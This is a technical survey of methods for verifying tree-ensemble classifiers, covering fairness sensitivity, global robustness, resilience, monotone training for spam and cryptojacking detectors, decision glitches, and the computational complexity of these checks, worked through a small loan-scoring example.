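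The main limitation is that the running time grows exponentially with the number of comparisons to combine, which depends on the model's features and thresholds. Thirteen trees are few compared with the hundreds in many boosted models. SViM can handle such models, but it returns a single pair instead of a description of everyone who is unaffected.

### Searching for realistic pairs

For the Adult model, 0.6% of test cases fell inside the boxes, compared with 23.5% of random inputs. Random inputs can combine feature values that never occur together, and so can the pairs that a solver finds. In one example from Varshney and colleagues, a model trained on the Adult data gave different decisions to a man and a woman who were both 86 and worked 99 hours a week without pay. This proves that the model is sensitive to sex, but it is weak evidence that any real person is affected.

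SViM therefore has two ways of steering the search towards realistic inputs. The first is an objective based on how common each feature value is. The thresholds in the model divide a feature's range into intervals, and the program counts what fraction of the data falls into each one. If π_i(x_i) is the fraction for the interval that contains x_i, the estimated frequency of an input with n features is

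π(x) = π_1(x_1) · π_2(x_2) · … · π_n(x_n).

SViM searches for the pair with the largest product π(x) · π(x′). MILP solvers work with sums, so SViM maximises the sum of the logarithms instead, which gives the same pair.

Multiplying the fractions treats the features as independent. Suppose 70% of loan applicants have an income of 50 or more, 20% have a debt of 20 or more, and half belong to each group. The estimated fraction of applicants who are in group 0 and have both a high income and a high debt is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07. If only people with low incomes had high debts, the true fraction would be 0, but the estimate would still be 0.07. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the objective works less well when features depend strongly on each other.

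The second method excludes combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. The solver Z3 searches for boxes that contain no data points, such as "income of 50 or more and debt of 20 or more" in the example above. Each box is then excluded by adding its negation as a constraint, called a clause. In the example, the clause is "income below 50 or debt below 20". In the experiments, each clause contained at most three comparisons, and SViM used up to 1,500 clauses.

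The frequency objective only ranks the pairs, so if the solver finds none, the model is fair for all inputs. Clauses, however, remove part of the domain. In the example, the clause excludes the only area where group changes a loan decision, so the search would find no pair and the lender might wrongly conclude that group never matters. An empty box may also describe a minority missing from the dataset. Clauses can make the evidence of unfairness more convincing, but a global proof requires a search without them.

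Varshney and colleagues measured how far the pairs were from the nearest data point, using only the features that had to stay the same. They used the distance to the whole region containing the counterexample, because the solver's choice of a point within it is arbitrary.

| Search method | Mean distance from the data |
|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.57 |
| Clauses | 0.306 |
| Frequency objective | 0.26 |
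| Both | 0.17 |

Using both methods gave a closer pair than the ordinary search in about 86% of cases and a more distant one in about 12%.

For sex in the Adult data, the distance fell from 0.99 to 0.108. The new pair is a man and a woman who are 46, self-employed and married, and work 50 hours a week. They are still not entirely realistic. Both have a doctorate but an education level of 13, which goes with a bachelor's degree in the nearest data point. Both, including the woman, are listed as "husband" under family relationship. Each value is common by itself, so the frequency objective does not penalise the combination.

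A clause forbidding female husbands would remove this pair, but it would also prevent the search from comparing any husband with a woman. To compare married men and women, the search has to let relationship change along with sex and require "husband" to become "wife".

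## Checking global robustness

Global robustness, which allows small changes to every feature at once, fails for almost every useful model, as with the loan applicants whose incomes were 49.9 and 50.1. A smaller tolerance does not help, because incomes of 49.9999 and 50.0001 also get different decisions. Zhao and colleagues note that counterexamples are inevitable whenever the decision depends on a continuous feature.

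A model can pass only if its decision ignores continuous features, or if the permitted values of a feature are further apart than the tolerance. For example, if incomes are whole numbers and the tolerance is 0.5, no applicant's income can change within the tolerance.

### Requiring stability only for confident decisions

Athavale and colleagues exempt inputs about which the model is unsure. They define confidence as the probability of the predicted class, so for two classes it lies between 0.5 and 1. For a confidence threshold κ, the property becomes

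for all x, x′ in X: if |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every feature i, and the confidence for x is above κ, then the decisions for x and x′ are the same.

The reasoning is that small changes to the input must flip some decisions near the decision boundary, so a good model should be unsure there, but a small change should not flip a confident decision.

Athavale and colleagues developed this property for neural networks, and Zhao and colleagues applied it to tree ensembles in 2025. In a boosted model, κ corresponds to a limit on the score in the same way as the margin p in a sensitivity check, with κ = 0.5 + p. For example, a κ of 0.7 exempts scores between −0.85 and 0.85.

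The solver again works with two copies of the model, but true-or-false variables for the thresholds are no longer enough, because they don't record how far apart two values are. If one income is below 50 and the other is not, the two could differ by 0.2 or by 90. Zhao and colleagues therefore include the feature values themselves and limit the difference between them. To test whether two given regions contain inputs within the tolerance of each other, it is enough to widen one region's box by the tolerance on every side and check whether it overlaps the other's.

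Suppose income and debt in the loan model may each change by up to 1, while group stays fixed. An applicant with an income near 50 and a debt near 20 can then cross either threshold or both, and so can reach all four regions for their group.

| Group | Income | Debt | Score | Confidence | Most confident opposite decision nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 50 | below 20 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
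| 0 | below 50 | 20 or more | −1.2 | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| 0 | 50 or more | below 20 | 1.55 | 0.82 | −1.2 |
| 0 | 50 or more | 20 or more | 0.8 | 0.69 | −1.2 |
| 1 | below 50 | below 20 | −1.2 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 1 | below 50 | 20 or more | −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 50 or more | below 20 | 0.55 | 0.63 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 50 or more | 20 or more | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In every region, a small change can reverse the decision for some applicants. The most confident of these reversible decisions is the rejection at a score of −2.2. An applicant in group 1 with an income of 49.5 and a debt of 20.5 gets this score, but an income of 50.5 and a debt of 19.5 would give a score of 0.55 and an approval. The property therefore holds only when κ exceeds about 0.900. No input has a confidence that high, so the model passes only because the property no longer applies to any input.

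A certificate of this kind should therefore state what share of inputs it covers. If only income may change, the applicants at −2.2 are safe, because crossing the income threshold takes them to −0.2, which is still a rejection. The model then passes at a κ of 0.83, and the certificate covers one eighth of the domain. The share of actual applicants in that region could be much larger or smaller.

In a model like this one, confidence does not reliably show how far an input is from a threshold. An applicant in group 1 with an income of 10 and a debt of 40 also scores −2.2, although no small change would get them approved. The score is constant within each region and jumps at its edge, so reducing the tolerance does not lower the smallest κ for which the property holds. The property suits neural networks better because their output usually changes gradually. Large tree ensembles may fall in between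 if they have many thresholds that each change the score only slightly.

### Finding the lowest threshold that works

Raising κ only removes inputs from the check, so a model that passes at one value also passes at every higher value. Athavale and colleagues therefore use binary search to find the smallest κ at which the model passes. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) defines a similar quantity, the minimal globally robust bound, and computes it with a mixed-integer solver.

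For a tree ensemble, a single optimisation is enough in principle. Among all pairs of nearby inputs with different decisions, the solver finds the one with the most confident decision. That decision's confidence is the smallest κ at which the property holds, which is 0.900 for the loan model.

Athavale and colleagues tested networks with up to 50 neurons. On German credit data, they found counterexamples for thresholds κ below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large input changes. Networks for income, law school and reoffending data passed at every threshold above 0.5, in at most 50 seconds per query. These three results may be less impressive than they look, because a threshold close to 0.5 exempts very few inputs. A network can pass there only if its continuous features hardly affect its decisions, and one that gives almost everyone the same decision would also pass.

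*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) proposes a more permissive version, which counts a change of decision only if the model is confident about both inputs. The loan model satisfies it when κ is about 0.77 or higher, because the worst pair has scores of 1.55 and −1.2. Two of the eight regions still have a confidence above that level. This version still allows a confident approval to become an unconfident rejection, so it makes most sense if a person reviews the unconfident cases.

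### Resilience and the stable part of the domain

Another approach starts from the test set. The usual robustness score is the percentage of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose decision an attacker cannot change. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, object that this percentage depends on the choice of test set. A model that is 70% robust on one test set could be 40% robust on another drawn from the same population.

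They propose a stricter measure, resilience. A model is resilient on a test input if it is robust on that input and an attacker cannot change its decision for any input in the surrounding neighbourhood. The neighbourhood represents inputs that could have been in the test set instead.

For example, the model correctly approves an applicant in group 0 with an income of 52. If an attacker can change income by 1, they can lower it only to 51, and the approval is robust. With a neighbourhood of 1.5 on either side, the test set might have contained an applicant with an income of 50.5 instead. The attacker could lower that income to 49.5 and cause a rejection, so the model is not resilient on the original applicant.

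In this example, resilience equals local robustness with a tolerance of 2.5, the sum of the two distances. The more original part of the work is a method for finding where a model is stable without test data. Its results apply to every test set. The fairness method described earlier relies on the same kind of analysis.

For a single tree, the analysis records which inputs can reach each leaf, with or without an attack. Suppose a tree approves incomes of 50 or more and an attacker can change income by up to 1. Incomes of 50 or more reach the approval leaf without an attack, and incomes from 49 to 50 can reach it with one. Incomes from 50 to 51 can also reach the rejection leaf after an attack. The tree is therefore unstable for incomes from 49 to 51. Each change uses some of the attacker's budget, and the analysis ignores attacks that exceed it.

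The implementation handles forests that decide by majority vote. Such a forest can change its decision only if at least one tree changes its vote, so the unstable areas of the individual trees form the starting list. For each area, the program works out which decisions the forest could give before and after the attack:

- If only one decision is possible and it is the same in both cases, the area is stable and leaves the list.
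- If the possible decisions before and after have nothing in common, the area stays on the list as unstable.
- In all other cases, the program splits the area into smaller boxes and checks them again.

If the program stops early, it treats all unresolved boxes as unstable. The reported stable region can then be too small, but everything in it is stable.

When income and debt can each change by up to 1, the loan model's unstable region covers 2% of the domain for group 0, where only the income threshold affects the decision, and 3.5% for group 1, where both thresholds do. About 97% of the domain is stable, but the confidence-based certificate covered none of it.

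Calzavara and colleagues point out that a stable region also gives a simple way to make any classifier globally robust. The classifier returns its usual decision inside the region and abstains elsewhere, so two inputs within the tolerance of each other never receive opposite decisions. The drawback is the share of cases on which the classifier abstains.

### How resilience changes the picture

Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on three small datasets, with an attacker who could change one feature. They compared ordinary forests with forests trained by TREANT, an algorithm designed to make forests resist attacks. The table gives results for forests of nine trees of depth 3. "Worst nearby test set" is the robustness on the least favourable test set they could build from 100 random variations of the original.

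| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Robustness | Worst nearby test set | Proven resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | ordinary | 74.7% | 65.6% | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| Diabetes | TREANT | 75.3% | 74.0% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Cod-rna | ordinary | 76.9% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Cod-rna | TREANT | 75.0% | 71.4% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Breast cancer | ordinary | 96.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Breast cancer | TREANT | 97.0% | 95.6% | 88.9% | 86.7% |

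The true resilience lies between the last two columns. The gap is about 2 percentage points or less in five of the six rows, so the analysis is not overly cautious for most of these models. On the breast cancer data, TREANT has higher robustness, but the ordinary forest is at least as resilient, so comparing them on the test set alone would have favoured the wrong model.

Using 20 threads, the method took seconds for nine trees and about 16 minutes for 17 trees. For the larger forest, the estimates improved little after about 120 rounds of splitting, so stopping early may give nearly the same estimates.

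### Properties for classifiers under attack

Attackers can often change some features more easily than others. A spammer can rewrite a profile in seconds, but getting an account with many followers takes money. In their work on security classifiers, Chen and colleagues call features that are easy to change "low-cost". To see what attackers pay, they examined 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those listed with longer names.

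Besides monotonicity, they define four main properties:

- **Stability:** changing one chosen feature by any amount moves the score by at most a constant c.
- **High confidence:** if the model considers an input malicious with a probability of at least δ, changing low-cost features cannot make it look benign.
- **Redundancy:** to evade such a confident detection, an attacker has to change features from several groups at the same time.
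- **Small neighbourhood:** if no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, the score moves by at most c·ε.

The high-confidence property inspired the definition by Athavale and colleagues, but the property allows arbitrary changes to a few features, while their definition allows small changes to all of them. The property also protects only the decision that a file is malicious, since an attacker has no reason to make a harmless file look malicious.

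Stability can imply high confidence. Changing group in the loan model moves the score by exactly 1, so every applicant approved with a score of at least 1, or a probability of at least 0.73, is still approved after the change. The small-neighbourhood property limits how much the score changes but does not directly constrain the decision. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the neural-network verifier Reluplex also defines global robustness by allowing small differences in predictions.

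### Training until no counterexample remains

Chen and colleagues build these properties into a model during training. Their model is a list of rules, such as "if the site does not use WebAssembly and has at most one web worker, add −1.99". The score is the sum of the values from all rules that apply. Every tree can be written in this form, with one rule per leaf, but training can later change the rules so that they no longer form a tree.

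One of their examples is a detector for cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining sites tend to run many web workers, which are background processes, so more workers should never lower the score. Training proceeds as follows:

1. XGBoost adds a tree, which the program converts into rules.
2. An integer-programming solver searches two linked copies of the model for a counterexample. In the example, a site with one worker scores higher than an otherwise identical site with three.
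3. The program adds a constraint that the rules for the first site must not add up to more than those for the second.
4. It trains the model for one more pass over the data, subject to all the constraints so far.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solver finds no counterexample, and then adds the next tree.

Gradient descent cannot work directly on rules with sharp thresholds, so step 4 uses a smooth approximation, which the program converts back before the next check. If the constraints ever contradict each other, training fails. Any model the loop produces is proven to satisfy every property, but the loop is not guaranteed to produce a model.

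Chen and colleagues trained 15 such models for three tasks. The table compares some of them with ordinary XGBoost models.

| Task | Model | Malicious cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | XGBoost | 100% | 0.3% |
| Cryptojacking | four properties | 100% | 3.2% |
| Twitter spam accounts | XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Twitter spam accounts | high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
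| Twitter spam accounts | five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Twitter spam links | XGBoost | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Twitter spam links | high confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% |
| Twitter spam links | stability | 92.9% | 3.3% |

The ordinary XGBoost models for the two Twitter tasks satisfied none of the properties. Chen and colleagues call the loss of performance moderate, but for spam links the high-confidence model raised 54 false alarms per 1,000 harmless links, compared with 15 before. The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for an ordinary XGBoost model.

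Calzavara and colleagues argue that stability across the whole domain is too strong a requirement because it essentially forces a model to ignore the features an attacker can change. The high-confidence results suggest that a weaker requirement avoids this. The high-confidence model for spam links detected 97.6% of cases, compared with 79.9% for an ensemble of the same size without the low-cost features.

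How much a property guarantees also depends on its constants. For the Twitter tasks, the stability property allowed a change in one feature to move the score by up to 8, enough to take a probability from 98% to below 2%. For cryptojacking, the limit was 0.1 for each of the seven features, so no two scores can differ by more than 0.7. Since the model classifies some sites as cryptojacking and others as benign, no site can have a probability above 67%. The high-confidence property applied only from 98%, so the model with all four properties satisfies it only because no input reaches that threshold.

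### Glitches

Decisions are often meant to change at a threshold. If a university admits everyone with a grade of 8.6 or more, applicants with 8.59 and 8.61 get different results. But it would be odd if the university rejected grades of 8.6 and 8.7 and accepted 8.65. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* calls this kind of reversal a glitch.

A glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature i, with x⁻_i < x_i < x⁺_i. The output for x must be higher than both of the others or lower than both. The glitch's magnitude measures how abrupt the reversal is:

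min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺_i − x⁻_i).

The original loan model has no glitches because each feature has only one threshold. The variant in which T2 splits at an income of 55 has one. For an applicant in group 0 with a debt of 10, the score is −0.2 just below an income of 50, rises to 1.8 at 50, and falls to 1.55 at 55. The smaller jump is 0.25, and dividing it by the distance of about 5 gives the glitch a magnitude of about 0.05.

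A model that is monotone in a feature cannot have glitches in that feature, but a non-monotone model does not necessarily have abrupt reversals. If a smooth model's output never changes faster than L per unit, no glitch has a magnitude above L/2, because the distance from x to the nearer of x⁻ and x⁺ is at most half the total distance. This bound does not help with tree ensembles, because their outputs jump.

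Deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if all trees have depth 4. A proposed glitch is easy to check, but finding one can be as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical clauses can all be true together. The proof turns each clause into a pair of trees and adds one extra feature, so that the ensemble has a large enough glitch exactly when the clauses are satisfiable.

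The search tool, Vikriti, gives an MILP solver three linked copies of the model. It also requires the decision to change and then change back, so it would not report the glitch in the loan variant, where both higher incomes lead to approval. The solver can look for any glitch above a given magnitude or for the largest one. An SMT version was far slower, and in 10 of 15 models it timed out on every feature tested.

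With MILP, Vikriti found glitches in all 15 models, and in every tested feature of three of them. The minimum magnitude for a glitch was only 0.001, with features scaled from 0 to 1, so these counts include faint reversals spread over a wide range. The largest glitch had a magnitude of 2.66. On five models, the search for the largest glitch reached the 5,000-second limit, but the solver still returned the largest it had found.

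Glitches were much rarer near real data. The study found 5,440 violations of local robustness around sampled test inputs in ten models, but only 177 glitches, 72 of them in a single model. For about 80% of the robustness violations, nearby training data contained both classes, so one would expect the decision to change there.

One glitch appeared in an XGBoost model that estimates whether a breast mass is malignant. More concave points on the outlines of cells usually indicate a higher risk. But within a tiny range of this feature, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. The glitch occurs for one particular combination of values of the other 31 features, which may not match any real patient.

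## Which checks stay tractable

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding a positive score is NP-hard for tree ensembles in general. The problem could still be easier for ensembles with few trees or shallow trees, and the four global properties need not be equally hard to check. In complexity theory, a problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Here, the input is the list of all the ensemble's nodes with their thresholds and leaf values.

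### Ensembles with few trees

A single tree is easy to check. Its highest and lowest scores are its highest and lowest leaf values. Comparing pairs of leaves with the overlap tests described earlier is enough to check monotonicity, feature sensitivity or global robustness.

A tree with n leaves has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of leaves, and comparing a pair requires checking each feature once. Local robustness is even simpler to check, and Chen and colleagues do so in linear time for a single tree.

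Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, combine several trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf receives the combined output of the leaves on its path. For m trees with L leaves each, the resulting tree has at most L^m leaves, which is polynomial in L when m is fixed. Three trees with 32 leaves each give at most 32,768 leaves and about 537 million pairs of leaves, which is feasible. Ten such trees give up to 2^50 leaves, or about 10^15.

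Ahmad and colleagues remark that feature sensitivity remains NP-hard when the number of trees is fixed and only the depth grows, but they give no proof and do not say how they measure the size of a model. If size means the number of nodes, the merging argument shows that the remark is false unless P = NP. The remark also conflicts with their statement that a single tree can be checked in polynomial time. It makes more sense if size means depth, because a tree of depth d can have 2^d leaves, so a running time polynomial in the number of leaves can be exponential in d. But a verifier has to read the whole tree, so the number of nodes is the natural measure, and by that measure the problem is tractable for a fixed number of trees.

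The exponent m is still a serious obstacle, and probably unavoidable. Ordyniak and colleagues show this with a problem equivalent to choosing a committee of people who all know each other, with one member from each of k departments. Their model has a yes-or-no feature for each person. For every two departments, one tree votes yes if the input selects exactly one person from each and these two know each other. With four departments, there are six such trees. Five more trees always vote no, so a yes majority of the 11 requires all six to vote yes. The model therefore outputs yes for some input exactly when a suitable committee exists.

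The number of trees here depends only on the number of departments, and the size of the trees grows with the number of people. If the exponent in the running time did not have to grow with the number of trees, the committee problem would have an algorithm whose exponent did not grow with the number of departments, which most complexity theorists consider impossible. This kind of evidence is called W[1]-hardness.

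Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extend the analysis to weighted votes, which include boosted trees. Among other questions, they ask whether a given set of feature values guarantees a decision. If the set is empty, the question is whether the model ever changes its decision. They conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones, although the earlier example shows that even ten trees can be too many.

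Having few features also helps keep checks tractable, because the clique method's bound of (2Kn)^d is polynomial when the number of features d is fixed, however many trees the model has. A query about two inputs has to consider pairs of regions, which at most doubles the exponent.

### Ensembles with shallow trees

Most boosted models have many trees of limited depth, where depth means the largest number of comparisons on any path. The table shows how hard each question is when the number of trees and features is unlimited and the features vary independently. "Published" marks a theorem from the literature, and "derived" marks a result that follows from the arguments below. An ensemble of depth 2 may also contain trees of depth 1, so a question that is hard at one depth is also hard at greater depths.

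| Question | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest or lowest score | polynomial (derived) | NP-hard (published) | NP-hard (published) |
| Monotonicity of the score in one feature | polynomial (derived) | polynomial (derived) | NP-hard (derived) |
| Score swing of one feature | polynomial (derived) | polynomial (derived) | NP-hard (derived) |
| Change of decision by one feature | NP-hard (published) | NP-hard (published) | NP-hard (published) |
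| Global robustness when some features may not change | NP-hard (derived) | NP-hard (derived) | NP-hard (derived) |

### Output range

A tree of depth 1, also called a stump, tests a single feature. Adding up all stumps that test the same feature gives a function of that feature alone, so the score of the whole ensemble is

f(x) = g1(x_1) + g2(x_2) + … + gd(x_d).

Each g_i takes only a few values, one for each interval between thresholds. The program finds the largest value of g_i for each feature separately and adds these values, which gives the exact maximum.

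A tree of depth 2 can make the best value of one feature depend on the value of another. This is enough to encode MAX-2-SAT, the NP-hard problem of finding how many clauses in a list can be true at once, where each clause has two conditions, such as "a or not b". Each clause becomes a tree. For "a or b", the tree tests a and outputs 1 if it is true. Otherwise it tests b and outputs 1 if b is true and 0 if not. The ensemble's score is then the number of satisfied clauses, so finding the highest score solves MAX-2-SAT.

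For example, every choice of a and b violates exactly one of the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", so the highest score is 3. Adding up the best leaf of each tree gives 4.

*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) proves the same result using vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices in a graph that touches every edge. For each vertex, a stump subtracts 1 from the score if the set includes that vertex. For each edge, a tree of depth 2 subtracts a penalty if the set includes neither end. The penalty is one more than the number of vertices, so leaving an edge uncovered always lowers the score more than selecting every vertex does. The highest score is therefore minus the size of the smallest vertex cover.

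### Monotonicity and score swing

Comparing two scores can be easier than maximising one. Let j be the only feature that may change, and fix it at two values, u and v. The difference ensemble used for monotonicity gives the change in score as the sum of the changes in each tree. In a tree of depth 2, there are three possibilities:

- The tree never tests j. Both inputs reach the same leaf, so the change is 0.
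- The root tests j. Each value of j leaves at most one more comparison, so the change is a function of one feature minus a function of one feature.
- The root tests another feature a. On a side where the next comparison tests j, the change is a constant. On a side where it tests anything else, or where there is a leaf, both inputs end at the same leaf and the change is 0. The change therefore depends only on a.

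In each case the result is a sum of functions of single features. The total change in score behaves like an ensemble of stumps, so its highest and lowest values are easy to find. In the loan model, for example, the change when income passes 50 depends only on debt.

If feature j has K thresholds, checking monotonicity requires K such calculations, one for each threshold. Computing the score swing requires K(K + 1)/2, one for each pair of intervals. The same argument works for any fixed number of free features, although the number of settings to compare grows quickly.

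It does not work when all features are free. The score swing is then the highest score minus the lowest, which is NP-hard to compute for trees of depth 2. One proof uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each edge gets a tree that outputs 1 if the edge's ends are on different sides and 0 otherwise. The lowest score is 0, when all vertices are on one side, so the swing equals the size of the maximum cut.

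At depth 3, the check is hard even with only one free feature. We can show this by adding a yes-or-no feature g at the root of every tree in the MAX-2-SAT model. Each tree outputs 0 if g is "no" and otherwise passes the input to the original tree. Changing g from "no" to "yes" then raises the score from 0 to the number of satisfied clauses, so the largest change g can cause over all inputs is the answer to MAX-2-SAT.

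The monotonicity case adds a stump that subtracts k − 0.5 when g is "yes". Changing g from "no" to "yes" then raises the score for some input exactly when at least k clauses can be true together. In the four-clause example, the largest change is 0.5 for k = 3, which violates the requirement that g never raise the score, and −0.5 for k = 4, which satisfies it.

### Changes of decision

Finding a change of decision is hard even with stumps. Varshney and colleagues proved this in 2026 using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a target k. For each number, their model has a yes-or-no feature and a stump that outputs the number for "yes" and 0 for "no". One more stump tests the free feature and outputs −k − 0.5 for "no" and −k + 0.5 for "yes".

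Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 12, the target is 15, and group is the free feature. The last stump outputs −15.5 for group 0 and −14.5 for group 1. The table shows three of the 16 possible selections.

| Numbers selected | Sum | Score, group 0 | Score, group 1 | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8 | 13 | −2.5 | −1.5 | no |
| 3, 12 | 15 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3, 5, 8 | 16 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no |

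Group changes the decision only if the selected numbers add up to exactly 15. If the target were 14, no selection would add up to it, so the model would not be sensitive to group. In general, the model is sensitive to the free feature exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution, so a fast sensitivity check would also solve subset-sum quickly.

The other questions about this model are trivial. Changing from group 0 to group 1 always raises the score by 1, so the score is monotone in group and the score swing is 1. No two trees share a feature, so every combination of leaves is possible. The scores range from −15.5, with nothing selected, to 13.5, with everything selected.

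The contrast comes from the part of the score that the two inputs share. In an ensemble of stumps, let r be the contribution of the features that stay the same, and let s and s′ be the contributions of the free features for the two inputs. The difference between the scores is

(r + s) − (r + s′) = s − s′,

so r cancels and the verifier can ignore it. A change from approval to rejection instead requires r + s > 0 and r + s′ ≤ 0, or

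−s < r ≤ −s′.

Here r does not cancel, because the verifier compares each score with the fixed boundary at 0. It has to find values of the shared features that put r between two limits, which is the difficulty in subset-sum.

An earlier proof by Ahmad and colleagues needed trees of depth 3. They used 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of clauses with three conditions each can all be true together. They add a clause that contains only a new variable v, for a total of m clauses. Each clause becomes a tree that gives 1/m if the clause is true and −1 if it is false. The score is 1 if all clauses are true, and at most −1 + (m − 1)/m = −1/m if any clause is false. The model therefore always rejects when v is false, and approves when v is true and all the other clauses are true. This makes it sensitive to v exactly when the original clauses can all be true together.

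This method does not work for depth 2, because checking whether two-condition clauses can all be true at once takes only polynomial time. Ahmad and colleagues therefore left depths 1 and 2 open. They showed that the problem is in NP, since a program can check a proposed pair by running it through the model. They also showed that the problem remains hard for any fixed number of free features and when all features are free.

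### Easy cases with stumps

Varshney and colleagues also found that stumps are easy to check when only a few features have to stay the same. The program first finds the largest and smallest contributions of the free features, one feature at a time. It then tries every combination of intervals for the fixed features and checks whether r lies between the two limits. Two fixed features with 20 thresholds each give only 21 × 21 = 441 combinations. If all features are free, the program only has to check whether the highest score is positive and the lowest is not.

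Small whole-number leaf values make stumps easy for any number of features. Dynamic programming, a method that stores partial results for reuse, can then list every possible value of r. It starts with 0 and adds the features one by one, keeping each distinct sum only once. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the list grows as follows:

1. After 3: 0, 3
2. After 5: 0, 3, 5, 8
3. After 8: 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16

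The eight selections produce only seven sums, because 8 occurs twice. The saving is much larger for longer lists. A hundred whole numbers between 0 and 1,000 have 2^100 selections but at most 100,001 different sums. Subset-sum is therefore hard only when the numbers have many digits.

Leaf values in trained models are usually fractions, but a program can round them as SensPB does. A result that no pair exists is still a proof after rounding, but any pair the program reports has to be confirmed on the original model.

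Restricting leaf values to whole numbers does not make the check tractable at depth 2. Adding a stump for a free feature g to the MAX-2-SAT trees shows this. When g is "yes", the stump subtracts k − 0.5. When g is "no", it subtracts one more than the number of clauses, so the model always rejects. The decision can then change exactly when at least k clauses can be true together, and all the numbers involved are small. Ordyniak and colleagues proved a similar result for majority votes with all features free, using trees that have at most five nodes and vote yes or no.

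### Global robustness

A global robustness check becomes a sensitivity check for group if the tolerance is 1 for group and 0 for every other feature. Global robustness is therefore also NP-hard for stumps, provided that some features can be held fixed.

The literal property is easier to check for stumps if every feature is continuous and may change by a small amount. If we move in a straight line from an approved applicant to a rejected one, in steps smaller than the tolerances, some step must change the decision, so the property holds only if the model gives everyone the same decision. Checking this requires only the highest and lowest scores, which are easy to find at depth 1. Such a model is useless in practice, so this case matters mainly because it shows that the features that must stay fixed make the problem hard for stumps.

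### Why solvers still succeed on large models

SViM solved sensitivity checks on models with hundreds of trees, although the problem is NP-hard even for stumps. This is possible because NP-hardness requires only that some models be difficult to check. The hardness proofs use specially constructed models, with many-digit leaf values or conflicting clauses. Training chooses leaf values to fit data, not to create a difficult subset-sum problem.

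In trained models, a feature's effect is often strong or weak enough to help a solver. If the effect is strong, many pairs of inputs may show a change of decision, and the solver needs to find only one. If it is weak, a bound may be enough to prove that no such pair exists. As with SViM's shorter gap constraint, a score swing below 2δ rules out any change of decision at a score margin of δ. For trees of depth 2, one feature's swing can be calculated in polynomial time, so this test is fast and sound, though incomplete.

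Cases between these extremes are likely to take longest. This may be why SensPB took far longer at a margin of 0.4 than at 0.15 on the same model.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grew exponentially, or like a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees, but time had no clear relationship with depth on small or simple datasets such as Ionosphere. Using a tenth of the trees in a random forest made the procedure 10 to more than 1,000 times as efficient.

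The number of possible solutions is also an imperfect guide to how hard a verification task is. Devos and colleagues describe finding the highest score over the whole domain as the hardest task by that measure. But for ensembles of stumps, finding that score takes only a simple calculation for each feature, while finding a change of decision is NP-hard.

### Training models that are easy to verify

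Another way to avoid NP-hardness is to train only models that are easy to check. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) call this verifiable learning and apply it to local robustness in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. In their large-spread ensembles, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the most an attacker can change a feature.

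The loan model does not meet this condition for any k, because T1 and T2 both split income at 50. The variant in which T2 splits at 55 meets it for changes of less than 2.5. An applicant's income can then cross one of the two thresholds, but no applicant can reach both.

Without this condition, attacks on different trees can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, two trees split the same feature at 10 and 12, and the input has a value of 11. An attacker who can change the value by 2 can fool the first tree by lowering it or the second by raising it, but cannot do both. A third tree is unaffected, so the majority vote is robust even though two of the three trees are not. A verifier that checked the trees separately would miss this. In a large-spread ensemble, successful attacks on different trees always involve different features, so the attacker can combine them if the total change stays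 within the limit.

For majority votes, the verifier calculates the smallest input change that makes each tree vote wrongly. It sorts the trees by the size of this change and checks whether the attacker can change enough votes within the allowed perturbation. The time is proportional to N + m log m for m trees with N nodes in total. Calzavara and colleagues train an ordinary forest and prune it until it meets the condition. They could verify the resulting models within seconds, and they consider the loss of accuracy acceptable.

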